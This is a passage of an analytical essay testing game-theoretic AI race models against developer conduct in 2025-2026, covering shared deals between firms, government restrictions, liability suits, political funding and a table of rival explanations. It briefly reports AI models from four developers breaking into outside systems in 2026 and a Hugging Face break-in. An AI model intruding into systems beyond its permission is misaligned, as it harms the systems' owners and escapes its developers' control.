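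Tegmark does not think competition is enough either. In July 2025 he said that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and called for binding standards like those for medicine and aircraft.

### Where the models' assumptions fail

In the 2013 race model, one team wins and the race ends. In late 2026, several companies sell AI models of similar strength, and a company that falls behind can catch up when it releases its next one. Some companies also profit from a rival's success. xAI's owner rents data centres to Anthropic, and Google sells access to Anthropic's models. In the race model, such deals reduce enmity, because a company loses less if it earns money from the winner. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so halving enmity doubles safety, up to the maximum.

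The race model may be too pessimistic on this point, but it is too optimistic in counting only the winner's precautions, because AI models from four different developers broke into outside systems in 2026. The assumption of a single winner could also become realistic again if one company's AI started improving itself much faster than anyone else's.

The simpler models also treat safety purely as a loss of speed. That is partly true, since OpenAI's monitoring used computing power that could have gone to research. But carelessness also causes delays. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after the Hugging Face break-in, and it would presumably have preferred to do a smaller amount of monitoring earlier and avoid the delay. The 2013 model leaves out this selfish reason to be careful, which applies to any developer that expects such trouble.

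In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions without seeing anyone else's. Real developers can read rivals' system cards and attack their released models, so they can react to some of what they find. They see much less of how a company uses a model before releasing it. According to the institute, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said that this testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". If the most important part of the race is now the use of AI to help build its successors, it is happening inside companies, where rivals can see least.

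Most race models leave out government. That simplification was reasonable for the United States in 2023 but no longer was by June 2026. Officials restricted AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI that summer (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). A company choosing its level of safety now has to guess what officials will accept as well as what its rivals will do.

The number of teams also changes. The AI Safety Index grew from six companies to nine, and Inflection, one of the first seven companies to make promises at the White House, is no longer a serious contender. Leaders influence how many rivals they have, because publishing research or failing to stop others from distilling their models makes it cheaper to join the race. Race models with a fixed number of teams can't represent this effect.

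### Other explanations for the same conduct

Even where developers acted as a race model predicts, something other than the race may have caused it. Law is the most obvious candidate, and liability may become more important. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Some people want strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm from its model even if it had taken reasonable care. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that this might not work, could limit open-source development and might push AI companies into their own customers' markets.

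Public alarm was rising too. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin report that it received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while groups favouring AI safety became a major source of campaign money. Companies that asked for a slower pace that September were therefore taking a position many voters supported, less than two months before an election.

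Federal pressure continued after the election. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. A developer that expects such a law has good reason to set up tests early, if only to influence what the regulator asks for.

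Each of these explanations covers some of the record and misses some.

| Explanation | Conduct it explains well | Conduct it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Developers published or expanded frameworks as legal deadlines approached | Anthropic and OpenAI wrote frameworks in 2023, before any of these laws applied |
| Liability | OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned a contract to test each other's models | The same two companies published each other's flaws in 2025 |
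| Public alarm | Developers endorsed a slower pace shortly before the 2026 elections | Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot |
| Government pressure | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, and two rivals kept quiet about cryptography | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview two months before the first export order |

The last column contains much of the best evidence that developers sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily. Two of its four entries show Anthropic acting alone and the other two involve only Anthropic and OpenAI, so none shows the whole leading group acting together.

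### About six companies over four years

The index has recorded 15 score changes for the five American developers, three for each. All five scores rose between the first two editions, four rose in the next, and four fell in the latest. When scores move together, the cause is probably something the companies share, such as a new law or a change in the panel. The 15 changes therefore provide little more evidence about the effects of competition than three independent observations would.

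There are just as few events to study, with one exchange of safety tests between rivals, one public promise to speed up because of a competitor's model, and one summer of break-ins. Each happened under different conditions, with stronger models and new laws each year, and nobody can check whether OpenAI would have tested o3 for longer in 2025 without DeepSeek.

Leaks distort the comparison further. Outsiders know about the rushed week of testing for GPT-4o because people at OpenAI talked to reporters. Another company may have tested its models just as hastily but look more careful because its staff kept quiet. It is therefore risky to treat OpenAI's record as typical or as unusually bad.
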